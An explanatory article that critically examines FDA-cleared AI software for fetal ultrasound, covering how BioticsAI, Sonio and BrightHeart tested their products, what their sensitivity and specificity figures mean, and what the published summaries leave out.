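Segmentation takes far more human work than plane classification, because people have to outline every structure instead of giving each image one label. For *FetalSegNet* (Turan Özsoy, Urtekin and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist and an obstetrician prepared 3,321 images from 217 pregnancies, with outlines of the fetus, head, arms, legs and heart. The network's encoder condenses an image into features, much as a classifier does, and its decoder expands these back to the size of the original image. For every pixel, the network then outputs five separate probabilities, one for each structure. They have to be separate because a pixel in the heart also lies within the fetus.

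Developers usually judge the result by its overlap with the expert's drawing, using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both outlines) / (pixels in the expert's outline + pixels in the network's outline).

If the expert marks 1,000 pixels, the network marks 900 and they share 800, the Dice score is 1,600 / 1,900, or about 0.84. A perfect match scores 1. Dice is also useful during training. A network trained only on the share of pixels it got right could do well while ignoring a small blood vessel, because the vessel occupies so little of the picture. *SEG-FAUSP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a pixel-by-pixel loss with one based on Dice.

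Their model outlines 13 structures in the fetal abdomen, several of which are also on BioticsAI's list. It did best on the bladder and the stomach, which show up as dark, well-defined areas of fluid, and worst on the inferior vena cava, a vein that carries blood back to the heart. If BioticsAI's network has the same weakness, a red mark for that vein is more likely than one for the bladder to be a software error.

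A completeness check needs only a yes or no for each structure, not a precise outline. A developer can get that answer, for example, by counting the marked pixels and requiring a minimum number. Turan Özsoy and colleagues assessed presence separately from outline quality, since a mask with ragged edges can still show correctly that the heart is in the picture. The FDA summary does not explain how BioticsAI's software decides from the pixels that a structure has been found.

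*FetalSegNet* and *SEG-FAUSP* both excluded fetuses with known malformations that would alter the anatomy under study, and Chen and colleagues also excluded poor images. This is a limitation for screening because a network trained only on normal anatomy may fail to recognise a malformed organ or may classify it as the most similar normal structure. Baumgartner and colleagues, by contrast, took cases from routine screening without selecting for normal anatomy. BioticsAI does not say which approach it took with its training images.

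### A stomach marked in red

The two cases below illustrate the consequences. They are inferences from BioticsAI's list of labels and its description of the colours, and do not describe real patients.

An operator saves the abdominal view that should show the stomach and the umbilical vein. AI-2 assigns the image to that plane. AI-3 finds the vein and the abdominal aorta but no stomach, so the software marks the stomach in red as not found.

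The stomach may be missing from the image because it contains no fluid. A fetus fills its stomach by swallowing amniotic fluid, and a blocked gullet (oesophageal atresia) can prevent this. Chen and colleagues list oesophageal atresia among the abnormalities that this view can help diagnose. But a healthy fetus may also have emptied its stomach shortly before the scan. A full stomach may be hidden because a rib casts a shadow over it or the slice is slightly too high. The network may also have failed to recognise a stomach that is plainly visible.

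The red mark is the same in every case, and it only prompts a second look. The clinician has to check the image and, if the stomach is there, change the entry to "found". If it is not, the operator can adjust the probe, or wait and scan again. A stomach that stays empty calls for further examination. If the clinic submits the images only after the patient has left, someone has to decide whether to call her back.

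A green mark for the stomach does not rule out an abnormality. In most fetuses with oesophageal atresia, an abnormal channel connects the windpipe to the lower part of the gullet, and enough fluid can pass through it to make the stomach visible. In situs inversus, where the organs are in mirror-image positions, the stomach is full but on the wrong side. BioticsAI's list has a label for the stomach but not for which side it is on, although ISUOG's minimum scan covers both.

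The kidneys raise a similar problem, because the list has a single entry, "Kidney", while *SEG-FAUSP* labels the left and right kidneys separately. If BioticsAI's software marks the entry green after recognising one kidney, a fetus with only one kidney would pass. The FDA summary does not specify whether the software counts kidneys.

### Transposition of the great arteries

In a normal heart, the aorta leaves the left ventricle and the pulmonary artery leaves the right, and the two cross shortly afterwards. In transposition, these connections are switched, and the arteries usually run side by side.

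If the operator has saved good images of such a heart, AI-1 classifies them as heart views. The four-chamber view often looks normal, so AI-2 finds its one heart plane. AI-3 checks for the four chambers, the wall between the ventricles, the two outflow tracts, the aorta and the pulmonary artery, all of which exist in this fetus. The software could mark them all in green, and the report template would list them as identified. None of the 47 labels indicates which artery leaves which ventricle, or whether the arteries cross.

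The network might not even label the vessels correctly. In nearly all the hearts it is likely to have seen in training, the vessel leaving the left ventricle is the aorta, so it could label the pulmonary artery as the aorta. The unusual arrangement might also cause an error that produces a red mark. For example, the pulmonary artery is often hard to see in the three-vessel and trachea view of a heart with transposition, and AI-3 might fail to find it there. But if another image shows the artery, the software may accept that one instead.

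A completeness check is more useful when the operator has not captured the views that would reveal the defect. *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence* (Day, Venturini and colleagues, 2025) examined images from 48 scans in which sonographers had to save one still of each of five heart views. Half of the fetuses had a heart defect, and three had transposition. The four-chamber view was missing from one scan, the right outflow tract from five, and the three-vessel and trachea view from seven. The last two views, which can reveal transposition, were the ones sonographers most often failed to save. Some of the gaps were operator errors, which a prompt might have prevented. In other cases the sonographer had judged that the view was not technically feasible, and a red mark would have changed little.

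BioticsAI's software would probably flag a scan in which the operator saved only the four-chamber view, because the pulmonary artery and the outflow tracts would appear in red. It is less likely to flag a scan in which only the three-vessel and trachea view is missing. Any of the five heart views satisfies AI-1, the outflow views can supply the aorta and the pulmonary artery, and the trachea is not on the list of structures. The interface may show the missing view in yellow for the clinician to check, but the summary does not specify this. *Performance of AI for Automatic Detection and Localization of Fetal Ultrasound Views* (Morisset, Amabile and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Sonio's software, not yet FDA-cleared at the time, with 40 labels for the chest and heart, compared with BioticsAI's 16. More labels would allow a finer check for missing views, but a check for presence would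 still miss a wrong connection unless one of the labels described how the vessels connect.

Software that follows the live video can supply some missing views without prompting the sonographer. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the standard views normally appeared somewhere in the recording even when the sonographer had not labelled them all. The tool in the PROMETHEUS trial labelled every frame during the scan and saved the views itself. BioticsAI's software receives only what the operator submits, so an operator who passes over a good outflow view without recording it has to find it again.

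## Tests of the software on stored images

BioticsAI ran a standalone test on stored images to measure how reliable its software's labels are. The results are in the summary that the FDA published with its clearance letter.

### The test set

The test set contained 11,186 images from 296 patients at one US site, about 38 images per patient. The images came from several GE machines. According to BioticsAI, the patients varied in ethnicity, body mass index (BMI), age and stage of pregnancy. Some were carrying twins, and some had fetuses with abnormalities, the company says.

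BioticsAI did not use these images to train the software or set its cut-offs. Doing so would have inflated the results, because a network can partly memorise its training images, and a cut-off suits the images it was tuned on better than new ones. However, BioticsAI does not disclose whether the test site also supplied training images.

The summary also leaves out who labelled the images, how many labellers there were and how they settled disagreements. This matters most for planes that lie close together, such as the transthalamic and transventricular planes of the brain, where two experts could reasonably label the same image differently. Some of the software's apparent errors may be such disagreements.

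### Results

In the table, sensitivity and specificity measure how well the software recognised what an image shows, not whether the fetus was healthy. For structures only, BioticsAI gave separate results for "diagnostically acceptable" images.

| What the software had to recognise | Sensitivity, acceptable images | Sensitivity, all images | Specificity, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 body regions | – | 0.934 | 0.989 |
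| 13 planes | – | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| 12 head structures | 0.948 | 0.881 | 0.991 |
| 9 face structures | 0.983 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| 16 chest and heart structures | 0.978 | 0.925 | 0.989 |
| 9 abdominal structures | 0.953 | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| 2 spine structures | 0.992 | 0.975 | 0.927 |

These results are good and fairly typical of the field. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that recognises fetal planes. For the common task of sorting images into six categories, the pooled balanced accuracy (the average sensitivity across the categories) was 0.93.

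BioticsAI's figure of 0.960 for planes is also a simple average of scores that vary considerably. The software recognised every image of the facial profile and 99.8% of transcerebellar images. It did worst on the view of the eye sockets (0.897), the lengthwise view of the spine (0.909) and the transthalamic plane (0.923).

Among the body regions, the heart had the lowest sensitivity, at 0.912. That label covers five views, including the four-chamber view, which also has its own sensitivity as a plane, 0.969. Different components of the software produce the two labels, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the software misses the outflow and vessel views more often than the four-chamber view. Those are the views that can reveal transposition of the great arteries, and BioticsAI gives no separate figures for them.

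Image quality made a large difference to the miss rate. The software missed about 5% of head structures on "diagnostically acceptable" images but 12% on all images, and the rate for the chest and heart rose from 2% to 7.5%. BioticsAI does not define "diagnostically acceptable" or report how many images met the standard. Some of the extra misses may do little harm. If the cerebellum is barely visible in a blurred image, the test counts a red mark as an error, but the mark could prompt the operator to take a better image.

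BioticsAI calculated its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the test data and recalculating the result for each. For the facial profile, the interval was 1.000 to 1.000 because the software had missed none of the profile images, so no sample could contain a miss. The software could still miss some in future use. If the test data had 300 profile images, for example, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1%.

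### False reds in a complete scan

The software checks a whole examination, so even a small error rate per plane can add up. Suppose an operator has saved one good image of each of the 13 planes, and the software recognises each plane as often as it did in the test. If its misses are independent, the chance that all 13 appear in green is the product of the 13 sensitivities:

0.960 × 0.965 × 0.953 × 0.990 × 0.981 × 1.000 × 0.897 × 0.998 × 0.923 × 0.975 × 0.955 × 0.909 × 0.969 ≈ 0.58.

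The other 42% of complete scans would show at least one plane marked red even though the operator had captured it.

The misses are unlikely to be independent, because some patients are harder to scan than others. Maternal obesity, for instance, tends to make the images less clear. *Limitations of Aneuploidy and Anomaly Detection in the Obese Patient* describes a study of more than 10,000 standard examinations in which clinicians detected 66% of major anomalies in women of normal weight but only 25% in women with the most severe class of obesity. Software would probably also make more errors on unclear images, so its misses would cluster in certain scans.

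The 13 miss rates add up to 0.525, or about one false red for every two complete scans, whether or not the misses cluster in the same scans. The share of scans with at least one false red would range from about 10% (the miss rate for the orbits), if the misses overlapped as much as possible, to almost 53%, if no scan had more than one.

The calculation also assumes that the published sensitivities apply to examinations, and the summary does not make this clear. The confidence intervals suggest that BioticsAI counted images instead. The interval for the femur plane is 0.944 to 0.966. If each of the 296 patients had counted once, it would have been about twice as wide. For a simple proportion p measured on n images, a 95% interval extends about

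1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

on either side. An interval as narrow as the one for the femur would need about 1,400 images, or four to five per patient.

The software needs to recognise only one of these images to mark the plane green. If every scan contained two images of each plane and all misses were independent, the share of complete scans with a false red would drop from 42% to about 3%. In practice, the second image helps less than this because two images of the same plane often share a problem, such as a shadow or an awkward fetal position. The software misses the orbits most often, and it would seldom have a second image of them, since the same formula gives about 350 images, little more than one per patient.

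The structures could produce more false reds than the planes. If the software had to find each structure in a single image, the published sensitivities imply that it would miss almost four structures per scan on images of all qualities, and between one and two on acceptable images. Here too, a second image would reduce the number.

A single false red does little harm, because the clinician can look at the image and change the entry to "found". Frequent false reds could do more harm if clinicians learn to dismiss red marks without looking. Readers could estimate how often this might happen only if BioticsAI reported the number of false reds per examination.

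### False greens

A false green, meaning a green mark for a plane or structure that is missing, is more serious because nothing prompts the operator to look again.

The specificity of 0.997 for planes makes false greens look very rare, but the software has many chances to make one. Suppose the operator forgets the transthalamic plane, for which the specificity is 0.992. Each of the roughly 38 images saved for that patient then has a 0.8% chance of passing for the missing plane. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one image does so is

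1 − 0.992³⁸ ≈ 26%.

On these assumptions, the software would fail to detect about a quarter of missing transthalamic planes. The same calculation gives 17% for the spine view and under 2% for the transcerebellar plane, whose specificity rounds to 1.000. The real rates depend on which images the software misclassifies. If it mostly misclassifies the neighbouring transventricular slice as the transthalamic one, the risk is higher in scans that include a transventricular image, as nearly all complete scans do. BioticsAI could have measured the real rates directly by removing one plane at a time from complete examinations and checking whether the software detected the gap.

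For structures, the published specificity may reveal even less, because it depends on which images count as negatives. Imagine 10,000 images in which the cisterna magna is not visible. Of these, 9,900 show other planes, such as the femur or the heart, and 100 are transcerebellar images in which the cisterna magna should appear but does not. If the software is right about all 9,900 but wrongly reports the structure in 90 of the other 100, its specificity is

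(9,900 + 10) / 10,000 = 0.991.

BioticsAI reports this figure for head structures, but the hypothetical software is wrong in 90% of the cases that matter for a completeness check. The 9,900 images are also easy for BioticsAI's software because its filters delete structures that do not belong in the plane.

BioticsAI does not explain which images it counted, but the intervals again give some indication. The specificity for the two spine structures has an interval of 0.921 to 0.931, which would require about 10,000 judgements. The test set probably contained about 1,000 images of the lengthwise spine view, enough for only 2,000 judgements. Most of the negatives must therefore have come from images of other planes. The software may still be good at noticing a missing structure in the correct plane, but the published figures do not show whether it is.

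### One clinic and one make of machine

Even if BioticsAI trained its software on "global data", as Iraola Iribarren wrote for Euronews (2026), it tested the software at one American site. One site can have diverse patients, but its sonographers are likely to follow the same protocol, use similar machine settings and save images in similar ways. The confidence intervals reflect only chance variation in this sample, not how results might differ at another clinic.

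Software of this kind often does worse on data from centres that did not contribute to its training. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp found that only 27 of the 78 studies in their review had tested a model on such data, and in those studies accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Of the 78 studies, 44 used the same public dataset or its derivatives. Outside tests are even rarer for fetal heart defects. *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities*, a systematic review, included 15 studies, only one of which tested a previously trained model on outside data.

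If BioticsAI's average sensitivity for planes fell by 6.4 points at a new clinic, to about 0.90, a complete scan with one image per plane would have 1.35 false reds on average instead of 0.5. This is only an illustration, because the studies in the review measured accuracy in different ways and some of the drops were much smaller. BioticsAI's test site may also have been new to the software, in which case the test results may already include some of the drop.

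Evidence is mixed on how much the make of machine affects accuracy. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp calculated a pooled accuracy of 0.95 for datasets from a single manufacturer and 0.90 for those from several. In a different task, outlining kidneys, *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) found that a model's accuracy varied by only 1.4 points across images from five manufacturers, though the model had the help of a box marking where the kidney was. BioticsAI avoids differences between manufacturers by restricting its software to GE machines, but these also come in different models and clinics can set them up differently.

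### Results by patient group

BioticsAI has emphasised equal performance across patient groups. Digital Watch reported that the technology is meant to address long-standing disparities in American maternal health. According to Data Phoenix's *BioticsAI's AI-powered fetal abnormality detection software has been cleared by the FDA*, Bustami thought it was harder to make the software reliable for all groups, especially those at high risk, than to develop the AI models.

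The only public evidence on how the software performs in different patient groups is one sentence in the summary. BioticsAI states that it also validated performance for subgroups by BMI, maternal age, gestational age, race or ethnicity, twin or single pregnancy, and presence of abnormalities "when appropriate". The summary gives no results or patient numbers for any subgroup, and does not specify how large a difference in performance BioticsAI would have considered unacceptable. FDA reviewers may have seen these results in the full application, but clinics deciding whether to buy the software, and their patients, cannot see them.

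Without separate figures for each group of patients, readers can't tell whether software with a good overall average performs poorly in one group. Suppose a tenth of the images come from women with severe obesity, and the software's sensitivity is 0.80 for them and 0.978 for everyone else. The average is still 0.960, but the software misses 20% of planes in women with severe obesity and about 2% in everyone else.

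Published studies show that such differences can occur but don't always. Of the 78 studies in Lundström-Imanov and Günalp's review, 11 compared performance across groups of mothers, and five of these found significant gaps of more than five percentage points by BMI, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. The share of all such products with gaps may be lower, because researchers may be more likely to check for gaps when they have reason to expect them.

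Other studies found little or no difference. *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence* compared a model's estimates of gestational age with standard measurements of fetal length. The estimates differed by two days on average, with no significant variation by BMI or ethnicity, but the subgroups were small. *Automatic Human Embryo Volume Measurement in First Trimester Ultrasound* reports that a mother's BMI had no significant effect on how well a model's outlines of the embryo overlapped with the reference outlines. It did slightly worsen the estimates of the embryo's volume, which the overlap results alone would not have shown.

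Even a real gap between groups can be hard to interpret. *Intersectional Disentangling of Temporal and Acquisition Bias in Fetal Ultrasound* (Elgebaly, Fournel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for software that estimates fetal weight, such gaps can come from when and how clinicians performed the scan. It also shows that comparing subgroups one at a time cannot separate these causes from demographic ones. If BioticsAI's software did worse for one ethnic group, for example, it might be because those patients had their scans later in pregnancy. Retraining the software on more images from that group might then do little to help.

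Some developers publish their subgroup results. In an abstract in *Poster Session 3* (2026), Spiegelman, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues reported a separate AUC for each of four BMI groups when physicians used BrightHeart's heart software. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It was 0.963 in the group with the lowest BMI and 0.996 in the group with the highest, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the results were no worse for heavier women in that sample. Readers cannot make the same comparison from BioticsAI's statement that it "validated" performance.

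Publishing the figures would not have settled the matter, because the subgroups in a test of 296 patients would be small. If one group had 30 patients with one image of the orbits each, and the software recognised 27 of the images, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%. That range is compatible with both excellent performance and a serious problem. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as obesity and ethnicity, would be even smaller. Outside researchers cannot easily supply the missing evidence, because public ultrasound datasets usually lack demographic information about individual patients.

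### Fetuses with abnormalities

Including fetuses with abnormalities makes the test more realistic, because clinics will use the software on them too. In these fetuses, BioticsAI measured whether the software still recognised the planes and structures. The correct label for a malformed organ is the same as for a normal one, so the test does not measure whether the software can detect abnormalities.

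Open spina bifida shows the difference between finding a structure and judging whether it is normal. In this condition, the spine has not closed properly, and the back of the brain is usually pulled downwards. The cerebellum often curves into a banana shape, and the cisterna magna may disappear. Software that labels the misshapen cerebellum "found" is correct for a completeness check, even though the shape is a warning sign. If the cisterna magna has disappeared, the correct result is "not found", which could lead the clinician to the diagnosis. How often the software correctly reports "not found" in such cases depends on its specificity in transcerebellar images, which BioticsAI has not published.

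The number of affected fetuses in the test is also unknown. By Cochrane's figures, about 1.8% of fetuses have a structural anomaly, so a representative group of 296 would include only about five. BioticsAI may have deliberately included more affected fetuses. If it did not, the overall results could be excellent even if the software failed on most of the abnormal cases.

Data Phoenix reported BioticsAI's claim that its "abnormality detection algorithm" is 96% accurate. The summary contains no such result. The claim may have come from the closest figure in it, an average sensitivity of 0.960 for recognising the 13 planes. If so, someone presented a measure of how well the software recognises views as a measure of how well it finds malformations. A 96% accuracy for abnormalities would also mean little without separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. Only about 2% of fetuses have an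 anomaly, so a program that called every fetus normal would be about 98% accurate.

### Sonio Detect's tests

Sonio tested its software in much the same way. The table compares BioticsAI's results with those for Sonio Detect's second version, which served as the predicate, and its third, which the FDA (2026) cleared in March 2026. All the results are for the second and third trimesters, but the test image counts for Sonio Detect also include first-trimester images.

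| | BioticsAI | Sonio Detect, second version | Sonio Detect, third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 11,186 | 36,769 | 22,496 |
| Makes of machine | GE | GE, Canon, Philips, Samsung | GE, Canon, Philips, Samsung |
| Views or planes | 13 | 18 | 40 |
| Sensitivity, views | 0.960 | 0.937 | 0.901 |
| Specificity, views | 0.997 | Not given | 0.993 |
| Sensitivity, head structures | 0.881 | 0.934 | 0.941 |
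| Specificity, head structures | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| Sensitivity, chest and heart structures | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.914 |
| Specificity, chest and heart structures | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.963 |

BioticsAI has the highest sensitivity for views, but it is not necessarily the most accurate product, because sensitivity depends partly on which views the software has to recognise. Sensitivity for views fell from 0.937 in the earlier version of Sonio Detect to 0.901 in the third version, while the number of views more than doubled. The third version has to recognise additional views, such as the palate and the ductal arch, a vessel near the fetal heart, and to distinguish between more views that look alike. Its average could therefore be lower even if it performs as well or better on the original 18 views.

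A longer list of views can reveal gaps that BioticsAI's 13 planes do not cover, but it also gives the software more chances to miss a view that is present. With a sensitivity of 0.901 and one image per view, the software would miss about four views on average in a scan containing all 40. The number would probably be lower in practice, because few clinics would need all 40 views in a routine examination.

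For head structures, BioticsAI's software had a sensitivity of 0.881 on all images and 0.948 on those of acceptable quality. Sonio Detect's third version scored 0.941, but Sonio does not specify in its summary how many poor images that figure includes. Compared with that figure, BioticsAI's software looks clearly worse on all images and slightly better on acceptable ones.

The specificities are even less comparable, because the two companies seem to have counted different images. Sonio's FDA summary for the second version gives an interval of 0.942 to 0.955 for specificity on eight head structures, which corresponds to about 4,400 judgements. Checking all 36,769 images for eight structures would have produced nearly 300,000, most of them on images with no head structures, so Sonio probably counted only images of the relevant brain views. If BioticsAI counted images from the whole body, as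 the spine result suggests, its test was easier, and its higher specificity of 0.991 does not show that its software produces fewer false greens.

Each company discloses details that the other omits. BioticsAI gives the number of patients and sites and a separate result for every plane, while Sonio's two FDA summaries give only the number of images and averages over all views. However, Sonio tested its software on images from four makes of ultrasound machine. Its summaries also describe subgroup analyses, which for the third version include geography and image quality, but they give no figures for these groups either.

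Sonio has presented a broader test in an abstract in *Poster Session 1* (2026). Morisset, Amabile and colleagues, most of them Sonio employees, tested a version of the software that the FDA had not yet cleared. They collected 34,001 images from 69 centres in the United States, Europe and Africa, and 18 expert sonographers provided the reference labels. The average sensitivity was 0.906 for 41 planes in the second and third trimesters. This is lower than BioticsAI's 0.960, but it is better evidence of how software might perform across clinics, because no single clinic's habits could determine the result. The abstract describes performance as robust in every subgroup, but again gives no figures in the text.

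To rank BioticsAI's software and Sonio Detect fairly, researchers would have to run both on the same images, with the same labels and list of planes. Barrientos and colleagues compared four research models in this way. BioticsAI did not include such a comparison in its summary, although Sonio Detect was the predicate device and both products work with GE machines.

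## Reader studies of software that flags abnormal findings

A standalone test evaluates the software without the clinician, who sees its output and decides what to report. Sonio and BrightHeart also had to run reader studies because their products flag abnormal findings. The rule for such software (eCFR, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*) requires results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population".

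### How a reader study works

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives advice on designing these studies. It formally applies to a related class of software, which marks suspicious areas on an image, but Sonio and BrightHeart used the same basic design, in which every reader reads every case twice, once with the software and once without. The two readings are at least four weeks apart, so readers are unlikely to remember the cases. In one version, each reader has the software for half the cases in the first session and for the other half in the second, so that any effect of the session itself, such as practice, cancels out.

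For each case, the reader answers yes or no to whether there is an abnormal finding, and gives a score for how confident they are. The yes-or-no answers yield sensitivity and specificity, and the scores yield the AUC. For example, a reader might score two abnormal cases at 80 and 40 and three normal ones at 50, 20 and 10. There are six ways to pair an abnormal case with a normal one, and the abnormal case has the higher score in five of them, so

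AUC = 5 / 6 ≈ 0.83.

Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect reader would score 1.

Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the AUC does not depend on how readily the reader answers yes. With the same five scores, a reader who says yes only above 70 has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 100%, while one who says yes above 30 has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 67%.

Because the same people read the same cases both times, a difference between the two readings can't be due to easier scans or more skilled doctors. But the readers work from saved images, so the study cannot measure whether the software helps or distracts the person doing the scan. Readers also know that no patient's care depends on their answers.

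Abnormal cases are also far more common in a reader study than in a clinic, because an unselected sample would have to be impractically large. If one fetus in 200 has a major heart defect, researchers would need about 20,000 unselected examinations to get 100 abnormal ones, and every reader would have to read them all twice. The FDA therefore accepts test sets "enriched" with extra abnormal cases, but warns that enrichment can change how readers behave.

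### Sonio Suspect

Sonio's study had 13 readers: five specialists in high-risk pregnancy, six obstetrician-gynaecologists and two radiologists. According to the FDA's (2025) summary, they read 750 images from 287 examinations at 47 sites, 37 of them in the United States. A third of the images showed an abnormal finding.

The summary's text gives an average AUC of 68.9% without the software and 90.0% with it. The results table lists the second figure as 0.909, which is probably correct because it fits the stated gain of 21.9 points. Contemporary OB/GYN's *FDA clears Sonio Suspect AI for fetal anomaly detection* (2025) also reported a rise from 69% to 91%. The confidence interval for the gain is 18.5 to 25.3 points, and all 13 readers did better with the software, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

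Sonio also tested the software alone on 8,745 images from 1,115 examinations. Sensitivity averaged 93.2% over the eight findings and specificity 90.8%.

| Finding | Sensitivity, software alone | Specificity, software alone | AUC, readers without software | AUC, readers with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly positioned great vessels | 0.877 | 0.933 | 0.616 | 0.872 |
| Missing or unusually sized vessel in the three-vessel view | 0.959 | 0.815 | 0.736 | 0.904 |
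| Missing ventricle, or ventricles out of proportion | 0.900 | 0.817 | 0.742 | 0.916 |
| Organs of the chest in mirror-image position | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.616 | 0.906 |
| Organs of the abdomen in mirror-image position | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.696 | 0.953 |
| Abnormal stomach (missing, double or too large) | 0.880 | 0.964 | 0.840 | 0.955 |
| Missing cavum septum pellucidum | 0.911 | 0.925 | 0.567 | 0.884 |
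| Missing corpus callosum | 0.976 | 0.859 | 0.646 | 0.899 |

Without the software, readers did little better than guessing on the cavum septum pellucidum, perhaps because they had to judge single images. A physician in a clinic who cannot find this space in one image can look at the next one or at a video clip. To recognise mirror-image organs, a reader has to know which way the fetus was lying, and the summary does not specify whether Sonio's readers had this information. If they had read whole examinations, they would probably have done better unaided, and the software would have added less.

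The list of eight findings includes wrongly positioned great vessels, a defect that a completeness check can easily miss. But the software missed 12% of these cases when tested alone. None of the eight findings concerns the face, spine, kidneys or limbs, so a fetus can have a serious malformation even when the software flags nothing.

False alarms could be frequent. The software automatically recognises the relevant views for seven of the findings, all except the missing corpus callosum, and the false-alarm rates for those seven add up to 0.595. If a clinic submitted one image for each of the seven, and the rates were the same in routine scans, the software would raise about six false alarms for every ten healthy fetuses. The true number may be lower, because Sonio's test set may have contained unusually difficult normal images. The physician can also dismiss a flag.

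On 4 June 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a version of Sonio Suspect that runs inside other companies' ultrasound machines instead of on Sonio's cloud. Sonio rewrote the code in C++ but kept the trained model, the findings and the indications for use. It repeated the standalone test on the same images, and the software scored almost the same, with a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 90.4%.

The 2026 summary reports no new reader study, although the maker of the ultrasound machine is now responsible for the user interface. The 13 readers used Sonio's own product, and another company's display might help them more or less than Sonio's did. The FDA's 2022 guidance lists the timing and appearance of the software's marks among the factors that can affect clinicians' performance.

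### Fetal EchoScan

BrightHeart's Fetal EchoScan analyses video clips of the fetal heart from scans at 18 to 24 weeks. The FDA cleared version 1.1 on 2 May 2025. This version added an optional web display but did not change the algorithm, so BrightHeart relied on its tests of version 1.0.

The software looks for eight heart findings. Three are structural: an artery that straddles the wall between the ventricles, a hole at the centre of the heart where the walls and valves meet, and an abnormal relationship between the outflow tracts, as in transposition. Three are size mismatches between the two ventricles, between the valves that lead into them, or between the valves that lead out of them. The last two are a heart that is too large for the chest and a heart that points in the wrong direction.

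In the reader study, 14 physicians read 200 examinations, each with all the images and clips recorded for the patient. This is closer to clinical work than Sonio's study, in which readers judged single images. Three paediatric cardiologists had decided by majority vote which findings were present.

| | Without software (95% confidence interval) | With software (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
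| AUC | 0.825 (0.741–0.908) | 0.974 (0.957–0.990) |
| Sensitivity | 0.782 (0.686–0.878) | 0.935 (0.892–0.978) |
| Specificity | 0.759 (0.630–0.887) | 0.970 (0.949–0.991) |

Lam-Rachlin, Punn and colleagues published the study in a peer-reviewed journal (*Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software*, 2026). Half of the 14 readers were obstetrician-gynaecologists and half were specialists in high-risk pregnancy. Of the 200 examinations, 100 had at least one abnormal finding. The average reader recognised 78 of these without the software and 93 or 94 with it. Of the 100 normal examinations, the average reader wrongly flagged 24 without the software and three with it. Readers were also more confident with the software and took 226 seconds per examination instead of 274.

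The journal article and the FDA summary describe the same experiment, so the article is not independent confirmation. A conference abstract of the study, in *Oral Plenary Session 1* (2025), lists BrightHeart as the affiliation of four authors, including the company's chief technical officer, who submitted the application to the FDA.

The cases were probably easier to read than those in routine work. Lam-Rachlin and colleagues included only examinations with interpretable clips of the four-chamber view and both outflow tracts. According to the abstract, some were fetal echocardiograms, detailed heart scans that specialists perform when there is a reason to look closely. In routine scans, these views are sometimes poor or missing, and the software's indications exclude such scans.

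BrightHeart also tested the software without readers, on 877 examinations. With inconclusive results counted as negative, its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.977. Readers using the software had slightly lower sensitivity (0.935) and specificity (0.970). The two tests used different examinations, but the comparison suggests that readers mostly adopted the software's answers and occasionally overruled correct ones. How readers respond to wrong answers may matter more in a clinic, where the software could make more errors. The FDA summary has no separate results for the cases the software got wrong.

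### Fifty heart defects in 10,000 pregnancies

Combining the study's sensitivity and specificity with a realistic rate of heart defects gives an estimate of how many alarms would be correct. According to the FDA's guidance, that rate has to come from outside the study, because enrichment distorts predictive values. The meta-analysis *First‐trimester ultrasound detection of fetal heart anomalies* pooled results for 306,872 fetuses that were not at high risk and estimated that 0.41%, or 41 in 10,000, had a major heart anomaly. The example here assumes a slightly higher rate of 50 in 10,000.

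It also assumes that every fetus with a major defect has at least one of the eight findings and that no other fetus does. The first assumption is reasonable for severe defects. In *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Fetal Ultrasound Findings*, Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues (2025) reported that cardiologists saw at least one finding in 278 of 280 examinations of fetuses with known severe defects.

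With the software, the readers' figures give

true alarms: 0.935 × 50 ≈ 47

false alarms: (1 − 0.970) × 9,950 ≈ 299

positive predictive value: 47 / (47 + 299) ≈ 14%.

Without it, they give

true alarms: 0.782 × 50 ≈ 39

false alarms: (1 − 0.759) × 9,950 ≈ 2,398

positive predictive value: 39 / (39 + 2,398) ≈ 1.6%.

A positive predictive value of 14% means that about seven women would go for a specialist heart scan for every defect found. That could be acceptable for a first screen because the scan is safe, though the wait for it can be distressing.

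If the unaided result reflected routine practice, physicians would suspect a heart defect in almost a quarter of healthy fetuses, which is not believable. According to Cochrane's figures, clinicians wrongly diagnose an anomaly of any kind in 0.2% of healthy fetuses at a single mid-pregnancy scan. The meta-analysis of first-trimester heart screening found a specificity of 99.98%, or about two false alarms per 10,000 healthy fetuses, and a positive predictive value of 95%.

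Part of the gap may come from what researchers count as a false alarm. A reader's "yes" is a first suspicion, while studies of real screening may count only diagnoses confirmed by a second examination. *False positive morphologic diagnoses at the anomaly scan*, a French cohort study, included only malformations that an expert had confirmed with a follow-up scan, and 8.8% of those diagnoses were still false. The first operators must also have suspected malformations that the expert ruled out, which the cohort did not include. But it is hard to see how clinics could refer 2,400 of every 10,000 women for specialist heart scans.

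### Why readers flag more in a test

When half the cases are abnormal, it makes sense to report a doubtful one. Imagine an appearance that is five times as common in abnormal hearts as in normal ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, a heart with this appearance has a 5 in 6 chance of being abnormal, or 83%. In a clinic with 50 abnormal hearts among 10,000, the chance is

(50 × 5) / (50 × 5 + 9,950) ≈ 2.5%.

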